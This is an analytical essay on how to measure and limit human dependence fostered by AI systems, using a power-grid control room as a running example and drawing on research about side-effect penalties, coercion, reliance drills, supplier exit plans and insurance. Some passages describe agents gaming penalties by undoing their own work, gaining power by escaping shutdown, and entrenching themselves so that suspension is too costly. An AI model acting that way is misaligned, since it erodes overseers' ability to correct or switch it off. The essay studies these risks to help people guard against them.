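Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduce a logic for expressing these properties. One example formula tests whether a car raises the risk of an accident by entering the opposite lane when another car is coming. Checking it means finding two policies that differ only in that action and comparing the probability of an accident under each. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that no program can check every formula in their logic. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in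 *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, found the same for a related logic, but checking becomes possible if the policies have no memory and make no random choices. The grid is easier to check because the engineers have fixed both policies and a period of 36 months. For any listed way of responding, a program can calculate the two losses and subtract one from the other.

The harder problem is that only one of the two courses of events happens. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that statistics about outcomes can't establish what would have happened otherwise without a causal model. Errors can also add up. If the engineers could be wrong by 5 about each loss, they could be wrong by 10 about the difference between them, so a system that seems to account for 10 might account for 20.

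Averages can also hide harm. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills the rest. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but the second treatment kills some who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients. Similarly, a grid system that strengthened one control room by 20 and weakened another by 20 would have an average effect of zero, even though it harmed the second control room.

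### Three baselines for the same loss

After three years, the fallback loss is 30. How much of it the system accounts for depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Loss under the baseline | Loss the system accounts for | Within the bound of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment: the staff go on running the grid | 0 | 30 | No |
| Ordinary automation: the company buys a typical product instead | 20 | 10 | Yes |
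| Staff training: an equally useful system keeps the operators in practice | 5 | 25 | No |

If the baseline is no deployment, the supplier is held responsible for every skill that fades because people use the system, including skills that would fade with any useful tool. The only losses excluded are those that would have happened anyway, such as through retirements. This baseline suits a board deciding whether to deploy at all, but it is too harsh for judging the supplier's conduct because it treats usefulness as a fault.

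If ordinary automation is the baseline, the supplier is responsible only for doing worse than its competitors. This is partly fair, because the company would probably have automated the grid anyway. But the supplier also escapes responsibility for any bad practice the whole industry shares. If every product left operators idle, the figure for ordinary automation would also be 30, and the system would account for none of it.

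The staff-training baseline separates the 5 that comes with this much usefulness from the 25 that a better design would have avoided. That 25 is the fostered dependence. If $U$ is the set of policies at least as useful as $\pi$, the avoidable part of the loss is

$$L(\pi) - \min_{\pi' \in U} L(\pi')$$

The "at least as useful" requirement needs some tolerance. Without it, if training the staff reduced the grid's yield from 110 to 109.9, the training system would not be in $U$, and the supplier might owe nothing for a loss it could have avoided by reducing the yield by only 0.1.

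This baseline is open to an objection from Richens and colleagues, who argue that comparing an action with the best available alternative confuses harming people with failing to help them. In their example, the first of two treatments never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, yet the comparison would count it as harmful to anyone whom only the second would have saved. A supplier might likewise object to being held responsible for leaving a control room at 100 because some other system would have improved it to 110.

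The objection is sound. A loss should count only if it would not have happened without the system and an equally useful system would have avoided it. The supplier in the complaint would then owe nothing. A loss of 25 would still count against the original system, because it made the control room worse and an equally useful system would not have. It also seems fair to compare the system only with designs the supplier could have chosen given what it knew at the time.

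People will still disagree about the baseline. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a patient who dies because an AI system missed an operable brain tumour, although the system is more accurate than doctors overall. The family compares the death with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under it are relevant. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about which default to measure harm against, and their definition leaves the default open. A supplier and a regulator would have the same argument about the control room, so the specifiers need to write down the baseline before deployment, when nobody yet knows whom it will favour.

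### What research on side effects found

Researchers who train AI agents by reward faced the baseline problem earlier. They wanted agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, without the researchers having to list everything an agent might damage. When an agent moves the world away from a baseline state, they usually subtract a penalty from its reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure that distance by what the agent can no longer reach. Let $R(x; s)$ be between 0 and 1, and higher the sooner the agent could get from state $x$ to state $s$. If $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $S$ is the set of all states, the penalty is

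$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

This *relative reachability* measure grows with the amount of damage, whereas a simple penalty for irreversible actions is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the grid example, suppose each month of delay reduces reachability by 1%. Without deployment, the state in which the control room is worth 100 has a reachability of 1. After three years of disuse, its reachability is about 0.70, because restoring the control room takes 36 months.

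*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, uses goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and $Q_i(s, a)$ is how well the agent could still do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\,\big|$$

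In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make agents avoid most of the damage, probably because breaking things makes many goals harder to reach.

Both measures track what the *agent* could still do, so they don't capture dependence. An AI system can keep the power on just as well after the operators have forgotten how to do it themselves. A measure of dependence would have to track what people could achieve with the system switched off.

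Attainable utility can reflect dependence in one indirect way. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A system gains in the same way if suspending it would be too disruptive. But the penalty would include this gain only if the agent's model predicted the board's decisions, which are hard to model.

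### Where the baseline starts

Side-effects researchers tried several baselines and found that each gave agents some bad incentives. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would be irreversible, so the agent takes it away from the customer. A grid system with this baseline would be held responsible for every operator's retirement and might try to stop operators from leaving.

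The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

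To prevent this, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent then has no reason to return the vase. Later work still uses this baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

The stepwise baseline has a serious flaw when applied to dependence, because each month's comparison starts with the control room as the system has already left it. If the specification allows a difference of 2 a month, the system can pass every month while the control room declines. When the system runs the grid for a month, the control room loses about 0.83. When it pauses instead, the staff practise and the control room gains up to 0.83. The difference is at most 1.67, so the system passes. If it runs the grid for 36 months, it passes every comparison, but the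 control room loses 30 in total.

Adding up the monthly differences doesn't help, because the total is about 59, nearly twice the real loss. Almost every comparison counts a month of relearning in the baseline's favor. Better calibration wouldn't help either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the strength of such penalties during use to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. If the undesirable outcome is defined as a monthly difference above 2, the method has nothing to limit, because the difference never gets that high.

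Making a stepwise penalty account for future effects solves only part of the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a grid system that had to take over the night shift to do its job would incur a penalty at that moment for the night-time skills that operators will lose, and would have no reason to arrange drills afterwards to preserve them.

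Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning. That suits dependence, because people want the system to offset lost practice by holding drills. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that the field needs a new baseline that encourages useful offsetting, such as closing the door, without encouraging the agent to put the vase back on the belt. A bound on dependence mostly avoids this difficulty because it limits only losses in one quantity, so the system gains nothing by undoing its other good work. The system could still stage small failures to give the operators practice, which is one more reason to require equal usefulness.

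"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Lindner and colleagues note that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. For the grid, inaction would have to mean an orderly handover to the staff. Inaction also differs from never deploying the system, because operators may leave the control room if they expect the system to replace them, even while it is idle. A do-nothing baseline would include those departures, so a comparison with it would not count them as an effect of the system.

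### Several systems at once

Suppose three suppliers each provide a system that runs a third of the grid for three years. In the grid model, operators keep their skills if they do at least half of the work, so one system alone would cost nothing. Two would cost 10 and three would cost 30.

Removing any one of the three would therefore save 20. By that test each supplier accounts for 20, which makes 60 in total for a loss of 30. But each supplier can truthfully reply that its own system would have done no damage without the other two. Game theorists would divide the loss using the Shapley value, which averages what each system adds across every possible order of arrival. Each system would then account for 10, within the bound of 15, even though the control room would be worth only 70. Bounds on single systems can't replace a cap on the total, however the engineers divide the loss.

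A supplier might also argue that it made no difference because a rival would have sold the company an equally bad system. Richens and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so, leaving Bob no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. To find the harm Alice did directly, they hold Eve's actual conduct fixed. Eve didn't rob Bob, so without Alice he would still have his clubs.

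By the same reasoning, the actual supplier accounts for the full 30, because the rival didn't sell its system. This is the right comparison for deciding what the supplier owes. But a regulator considering a ban on one product should take into account that customers would switch to the rival.

### Good advice and willing users

Suppose the system advises the company to dismiss ten idle operators, which would save 1 a month. The figures are correct, the company agrees, and the dismissals account for 20 of the 30 lost. The supplier can say the company made the decision.

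Richens and colleagues allow an analyst to leave out effects that pass through other people's choices. If the engineers did so here, the system would account for none of the 20. But a fallback usually decays because somebody chooses to stop hiring, cancel a drill or retire, so the property would cover almost nothing if the engineers left out all such choices.

A better baseline is an equally useful adviser that also tells the company how dismissing the operators would affect the cost of suspension. Suspension in year three would cost 40 with the dismissals and 20 without them. If the company would have dismissed the operators even after hearing this, the system added nothing to that cost. If the company would have kept them, the system added 20, even though everything it said was true. The engineers could estimate which is more likely by giving the two versions of the advice to similar companies.

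The same reasoning applies to people who want to be dependent. Many people are happy to forget how to do a tedious job, and a region might knowingly decide it doesn't want a control room. If its people would turn down training from any supplier, the loss would also be 30 with an equally useful system that offered training, so nobody has fostered the dependence.

That defence has limits. The region's choice doesn't bind its neighbours, who might suffer in a blackout. And once a board has lost its control room, it has good reasons to keep the system and may conclude that it never needed the alternative, so its preference before deployment is better evidence of what it wanted.

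### Offers, threats and what people are owed

Philosophers who study coercion need a baseline to distinguish threats from offers. A threat makes people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces much of the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer.

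The same ambiguity arises if the grid's supplier refuses in year three to renew the contract unless the company lifts a safety limit that prevents a harm of 25. The region is left with 110 − 25 = 85 if the company agrees and 70 if it doesn't.

| What the region would otherwise have | Value | The demand is |
|---|---|---|
| The usual renewal, with the limit in place | 110 | A threat |
| No contract, with the control room as it now is | 70 | An offer |
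| No contract, with the control room that a staff-training system would have left | 95 | A threat |

Hillel Steiner's test, which *Coercive Offers* describes and disputes, compares the demand with what would have happened if nobody had made it. If the contract would have run out anyway, the demand counts as an offer. Like the stepwise baseline, this test is flawed because it takes three years of decay as given, since the comparison begins on the day of the demand.

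Alan Wertheimer's test from 1987 fits the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer considers a proposal coercive if refusing would leave people worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the control room is worth 95, the region would lose 15 by refusing but avoid a harm of 25, so the company could reasonably refuse. If it is worth 70, the region would lose 40. The extra 25, which comes from fostered dependence, takes away the company's reasonable alternative. The test's other condition turns on whether the region *ought* to have a control room worth 95, which depends on what the supplier promised or what the law required.

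The supplier could instead raise its fee by 39 in year three. The region would be left with 71, more than the 70 it would get from its own staff, so both sides would gain from the deal. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with an arrangement that benefits both sides and that neither had to enter, a view Richard calls the nonworseness claim in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*. But the region had 100 before the system arrived. If the supplier caused the decline and could have avoided it, the region's gain of 1 over using its own staff is a poor defence of the higher fee.

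These tests apply only when someone makes a demand. Nozick's account requires one party to communicate a proposal to the other, and an AI system that only runs the grid makes no proposal. Wertheimer's question about what people are owed still applies, even without a demand. The board could answer it when it buys the system by stating in the contract what control room staff must still be able to do in year three.

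## Keeping a working alternative, and what it costs

If a contract requires a working control room in year three, somebody has to pay to keep one working until then. Suppose the power company can keep its control-room staff in practice for 2 a month, and that this holds the fallback loss at 5. The grid then yields 108 instead of 110, and in year three the control room is worth 95 instead of 70.

With practice, suspending the system after three years means losing 108 − 95 = 13, compared with 40 without practice. Practice uses up a fifth of what the company gained by deploying the system, so the forgone benefit falls from 10 to 8. If an engineer finds the fault with an expected harm of 25, the board suspends the system and the region gets 95, whereas without practice the board would leave it on and the region would get 85.

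A cost of 2 a month for practice is optimistic. In the grid model, the staff keep their skills only if they do half of the work, which would cost 7.5 a month with a control room worth 95. Practice at 2 a month would have to maintain skills almost four times as efficiently as ordinary work. That seems possible if the practice concentrates on rare and difficult situations or takes place largely in a simulator. But in the simulation of AI-free practice described earlier, people had to do 40% of their tasks unaided to keep even half of full capability.

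### Drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people by secretly putting mistakes into the AI's advice. In the paper's example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks it and warns the doctor. The hospital might retrain doctors who keep missing errors. Where a planted mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice.

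The organisation that uses the AI would pay, perhaps in return for lower insurance premiums. Hunter and colleagues expect specialist firms to sell drills much as they now sell phishing simulations, which send employees fake scam emails. But Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training attached to such simulations didn't make people better at resisting phishing, and may have made them worse. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills with about 150 medical students but report no results.

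A planted error shows whether an operator notices bad advice. It doesn't show whether the operator could run the grid for a month, and to learn that, the company has to take the system away. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests trials that temporarily remove an AI tool to test whether the work carries on safely. In the simulation in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), AI assistance goes off at regular intervals, and the change in unaided performance between one interval and the next gives the rate at which skill is growing or shrinking:

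$$\text{drift} \approx \frac{Q_H(t_{m+1}) - Q_H(t_m)}{\Delta t}$$

Here $Q_H$ is average performance without AI and $\Delta t$ is the time between tests. A control room that scored 95 in month 6 and 90 in month 12 would have a drift of −10 a year. The simulation also includes harder versions of familiar tasks and some unfamiliar ones, which would help expose staff who had learned only the standard drill.

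*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) goes further and recommends that military and aerospace operators regularly rotate through periods of work without AI. Commanders would treat operators' measured performance without AI as a sign of readiness, alongside the state of the equipment. This seems right for the grid too, since one drill can both measure the fallback and help maintain it. But these are proposals and simulations, and better evidence on practice comes from an industry that has relied on automation for decades.

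### Manual flying

Airline pilots use the autopilot for most of a flight but must be able to take over at any moment. In the United States, they must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted a rise in manual handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019 it has also required simulator training in manual flying at low speed and in recovering from a loss of control.

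Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots, including those who said they rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, grid operators who practise only the physical steps of switching power lines could lose the ability to work out which lines to switch. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites similar findings from other safety-critical professions, where skill retention depends on task complexity, initial training and practice.

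In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA couldn't tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't know whether they were following its advice on manual flying.

Airlines pay for the training, and presumably pass much of the expense on to passengers. They already have two pilots on every flight, so to keep them in practice they pay only for training time and simulators. A power company that has automated its control room would also have to pay the salaries of people it no longer needs day to day.

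### Exit plans for technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business or harming the service to their clients (EU, 2022). Firms must also write exit plans, test them, and identify alternatives.

The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports on the largest euro-area banks, which it supervises. At the end of 2023, changing supplier would have been difficult or impossible for 82% of the critical functions these banks had outsourced. For 95% of that group, bringing the work back in-house would also have been difficult or impossible, so the banks had no easy fallback for about 78% of their outsourced critical functions. Half of the money they spent on critical outside services went to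 only 30 suppliers.

More than a year after DORA took effect, ECB supervisory board member Tuominen (2026) wrote in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks were behind in renegotiating contracts and planning for disruptions. Cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. Supervisors have begun to examine exit strategies during on-site inspections, according to the consultancy KPMG.

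The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs, 2026) counted 3,383 major technology incidents at financial firms in 2025, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that dependence on outside suppliers drove nearly a third of them. These figures show that the risk is real, but not how many firms could leave a supplier if they had to.

Testing an exit properly is also risky. Tuominen reports that 38% of the major incidents at banks in 2025 began with a change to an IT system. Moving a critical service to another supplier is a large change of this kind, so a bank has good reason to test its plan only on paper. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of an industry conference held that year, argues that resilience needs frequent drills that include senior managers, as well as theoretical exercises.

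Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI in finance. He argues that a human fallback counts only if its staff can still work competently without the AI and practise often enough to stay competent. If a firm has let the manual process decay, the fallback is "fictional", whatever is in the firm's records.

One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions while a call centre stands ready to take over. The main danger is that managers will shrink the call centre until it can no longer handle the calls. In another example, a firm has replaced a rule-based program for monitoring payments with an AI model and scrapped the old program. Shelby suggests that the firm could maintain a set of the old rules as a fallback. That would be cheaper than keeping people in practice, and a power company might do something similar with its older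 grid software, but somebody would have to update that software whenever the grid changed.

### Plans for closing a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to be able to let a large bank fail without bringing down the economy. They now require such banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how to wind up the bank while keeping its essential services running. The banks pay for the planning and must also issue debt that can absorb losses if they fail.

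American regulators have enforced the planning requirement. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. When Wells Fargo hadn't fixed its plan by December, they barred it from certain kinds of expansion until it did. The penalty worked partly because it didn't threaten any existing service. A regulator could similarly forbid the power company to give its AI system control of more of the grid until the company's staff had passed a drill.

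Authorities don't always use the plans they prepare. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, later concluded that they could have carried out the plan. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up the bank was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. A resolution plan makes closing a bank less harmful, but the authorities still compare it with their other options. The grid's board would do the same, so it needs a fallback good enough to choose under pressure.

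### A second supplier

A company can also keep a second AI supplier ready, or divide the work between two. Shelby recommends connecting AI models to other software through an intermediate layer, so that a firm can replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the system. The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude showed that a large organisation can change models in months when others are available.

The second supplier's system may have the same fault. In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make programs safer by writing several versions independently and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. AI models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors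 in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

But a second supplier can be worth having even if most faults are shared. Suppose a rival on standby costs 1 a month and could take over at once with a system worth 108. If a fault affects only the current system, the company switches and gets 108, instead of 85 from running the faulty one. Let $q$ be the chance that a fault is present in the fourth year and $s$ the share of faults that affect both systems. The standby contract is then worth

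$$24\,q(1-s) - 1$$

a month in that year. If $q$ is one in five, the contract pays for itself unless the two systems share more than 79% of their faults.

The objection is right about shared faults. A second supplier doesn't help with those, and having one makes the company less willing to pay for practice, because practice now matters only when both systems have failed. With $q$ at one in five, a company with one supplier would gain 0.4 a month from practice, after paying the 2 a month it costs. If the company also had a rival system on standby, and the two systems shared half their faults, it would lose 0.8 a month by practising. A regulator worried about industry-wide faults therefore can't accept a second AI supplier as a substitute for a control room.

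### Caps on a system's share of the work

If the system is capped at half of the work, the control room can still achieve 100 without it, so suspending it lowers the grid's yield by only 5. But the grid then yields 105 instead of 110 while the system is running, so the cap halves the system's benefit.

The most familiar caps limit a single firm's market share. Since 1994, American law has generally barred a bank from acquiring a bank in another state if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. The law exempts acquisitions of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase, already above 10%, to buy First Republic in May 2023. Such exceptions can leave the system more concentrated after an emergency than before it.

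A cap introduced late can be hard to enforce. In 2020 the organisation that runs India's instant payment network said that no app should handle more than 30% of payments. PhonePe and Google Pay were already well above that, and enforcing the cap would have meant turning away their customers. The organisation postponed the deadline to the end of 2024, and then to the end of 2026. The grid's board would have a similar problem if it introduced a cap in year three, because the cap would send half the work to staff who were badly out of practice.

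### Who declines to pay

The table compares the measures in year three. A measure is worth its price to the region that year if the chance of a fault with a harm of 25 is higher than the figure in the last column.

| Measure | Monthly price | Control room | Cost of suspending all AI | Worth it if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 40 | – |
| Practice | 2 | 95 | 13 | 17% |
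| A second AI supplier on standby | 1 | 70 | 39 | 4% if the systems share no faults, 8% if they share half |
| Half of the work stays with the staff | 5 | 100 | 5 | 25% |

An operator who thinks serious faults are rare will therefore not pay for practice, and may be right. If practice cost 7.5 a month instead of 2, the threshold would be 43%. Practice is also worthless if the only likely faults would do less than 15 in harm, because the operator would do at least as well to keep running the faulty system as to hand the grid to a control room worth 95.

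Timing also discourages companies from paying for practice. Suppose the chance of such a fault is one in five each month, and the company starts paying for practice in month 6, when the fallback loss reaches 5. Practice loses money at first, because an unpractised control room would still have been good enough. The company breaks even only in month 36, so a manager who expects to leave after two years would save money by cancelling the practice.

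The most serious case is an operator that doesn't bear the harm. If 20 of the 25 fell on a neighbouring region, the company would keep the faulty system running with or without practice, so it would gain nothing from the 2 a month that practice costs. A regulator would have to require the practice and be ready to order the suspension. If the company obeyed that order, its customers would lose 8 with practice and 35 without it.

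### Why insurance may not help

Customers might reward a firm for keeping its staff's skills if they could tell which firms had done so. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) studies professional firms, such as radiology practices, whose AI-written reports look equally good whether or not anyone there could still catch a mistake. A firm that has kept its skills can prove it by promising to pay clients for errors it misses, because it expects to miss fewer, and so pay out less, than a firm that hasn't.

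For example, suppose the AI makes an error in 10% of cases. A skilled practice catches 80% of these errors and an unskilled one catches 20%. A promise to pay 100 for each missed error costs the skilled practice 2 per case on average and the unskilled one 8. If clients will pay an extra 5 per case for a practice that makes this promise, only the skilled practice gains by making it.

More valuable work calls for larger promises, and a practice can't credibly promise more than it and its insurer could pay. Suppose it has 100 of its own and an insurer covers another 300. If the insurer charges every practice the same premium, the insured part costs a skilled practice as much as an unskilled one. Only the practice's own 100 separates them, so the difference in cost is still 6. In Bauer's model, the amount that does this separating work is at most

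$$W + (1+\lambda)\,q_a K$$

where $W$ is the practice's own capital, $K$ is the insurer's, $\lambda$ is the insurer's markup, and $q_a$ is the chance that an audit reveals the practice's true skill. Without audits, $q_a$ is 0 and the insurer's money adds nothing. With perfect audits and no markup, the difference in cost rises from 6 to 24.

Insurance also weakens the incentive to keep skills, because the insurer pays for some of the mistakes. The effect is worse if the insurer charges skilled and unskilled practices the same, since the skilled ones then subsidise the others. Audits of staffing rosters and drill records remove this subsidy. But in Bauer's account, insurers have too little reason to audit, because much of the benefit goes to clients who want to tell good practices from bad ones.

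These results come from a theoretical model, and the market it describes favours skill more than the grid does. Patients and hospitals can choose another radiology practice, but households usually can't choose who runs their grid, so the power company wouldn't win customers by proving that its operators had kept up their skills. An insurer that covered the company's liability for blackouts could still require drills, and would have a reason to if it expected to pay for the damage.

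### Is an unused fallback a waste?

Keeping a fallback means paying skilled people to prepare for something that may never happen, as with fire brigades and spare power stations. The grid's thresholds show when the expense is reasonable. A fallback also has value even when nobody uses it, because it limits how much the supplier can raise its fee. Practice lowers the most that the supplier could add in year three from just under 40 to just under 13. If the supplier would add as much as it could, practice at 2 a month would leave the region 25 better off. Practice would be worth paying for if the chance of such a demand were above about 7%, even if the system never had a fault.

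The objection is stronger when the system is much better than people could ever be. If the system yielded 130, practice would not make the board willing to act on a fault of 25. Practice would still protect the region against larger faults and sudden failures, but a smaller team that could keep hospitals and water pumps running might do that for less money.

### Leaving existing systems running

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale if they want to stop companies from building more dangerous AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists ways governments could lose this ability. One is dependence. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible losses from restraint grow, even if the danger of continuing is greater. Investors who have paid for data centres also lose money if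 progress stops. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. He expects it to give AI companies more political influence, which would in turn increase dependence and public support for AI.

He suggests restricting the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. On the grid, this would be like forbidding an upgrade that raises the yield from 110 to 118. The ban loses 8 a month no matter how weak the control room has become, because nobody has to use it. Suspending the existing system in year three would lose 40.

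This is a good way to make a limit easier to enforce, but it covers only dangers from new systems. It doesn't help with a fault in the system that already runs the grid, and the control room keeps losing 10 a year during the ban. Barnett also assumes that existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. If they were, governments would have to control their use, which is much harder because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few.

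To keep existing AI systems running while training stops, countries would also have to convince each other that their data centres were running old models and not training new ones. Barnett wants governments to develop chip-monitoring technology now. If they don't trust it when training has to stop, they may have to switch the chips off altogether, and people would lose the existing systems as well.
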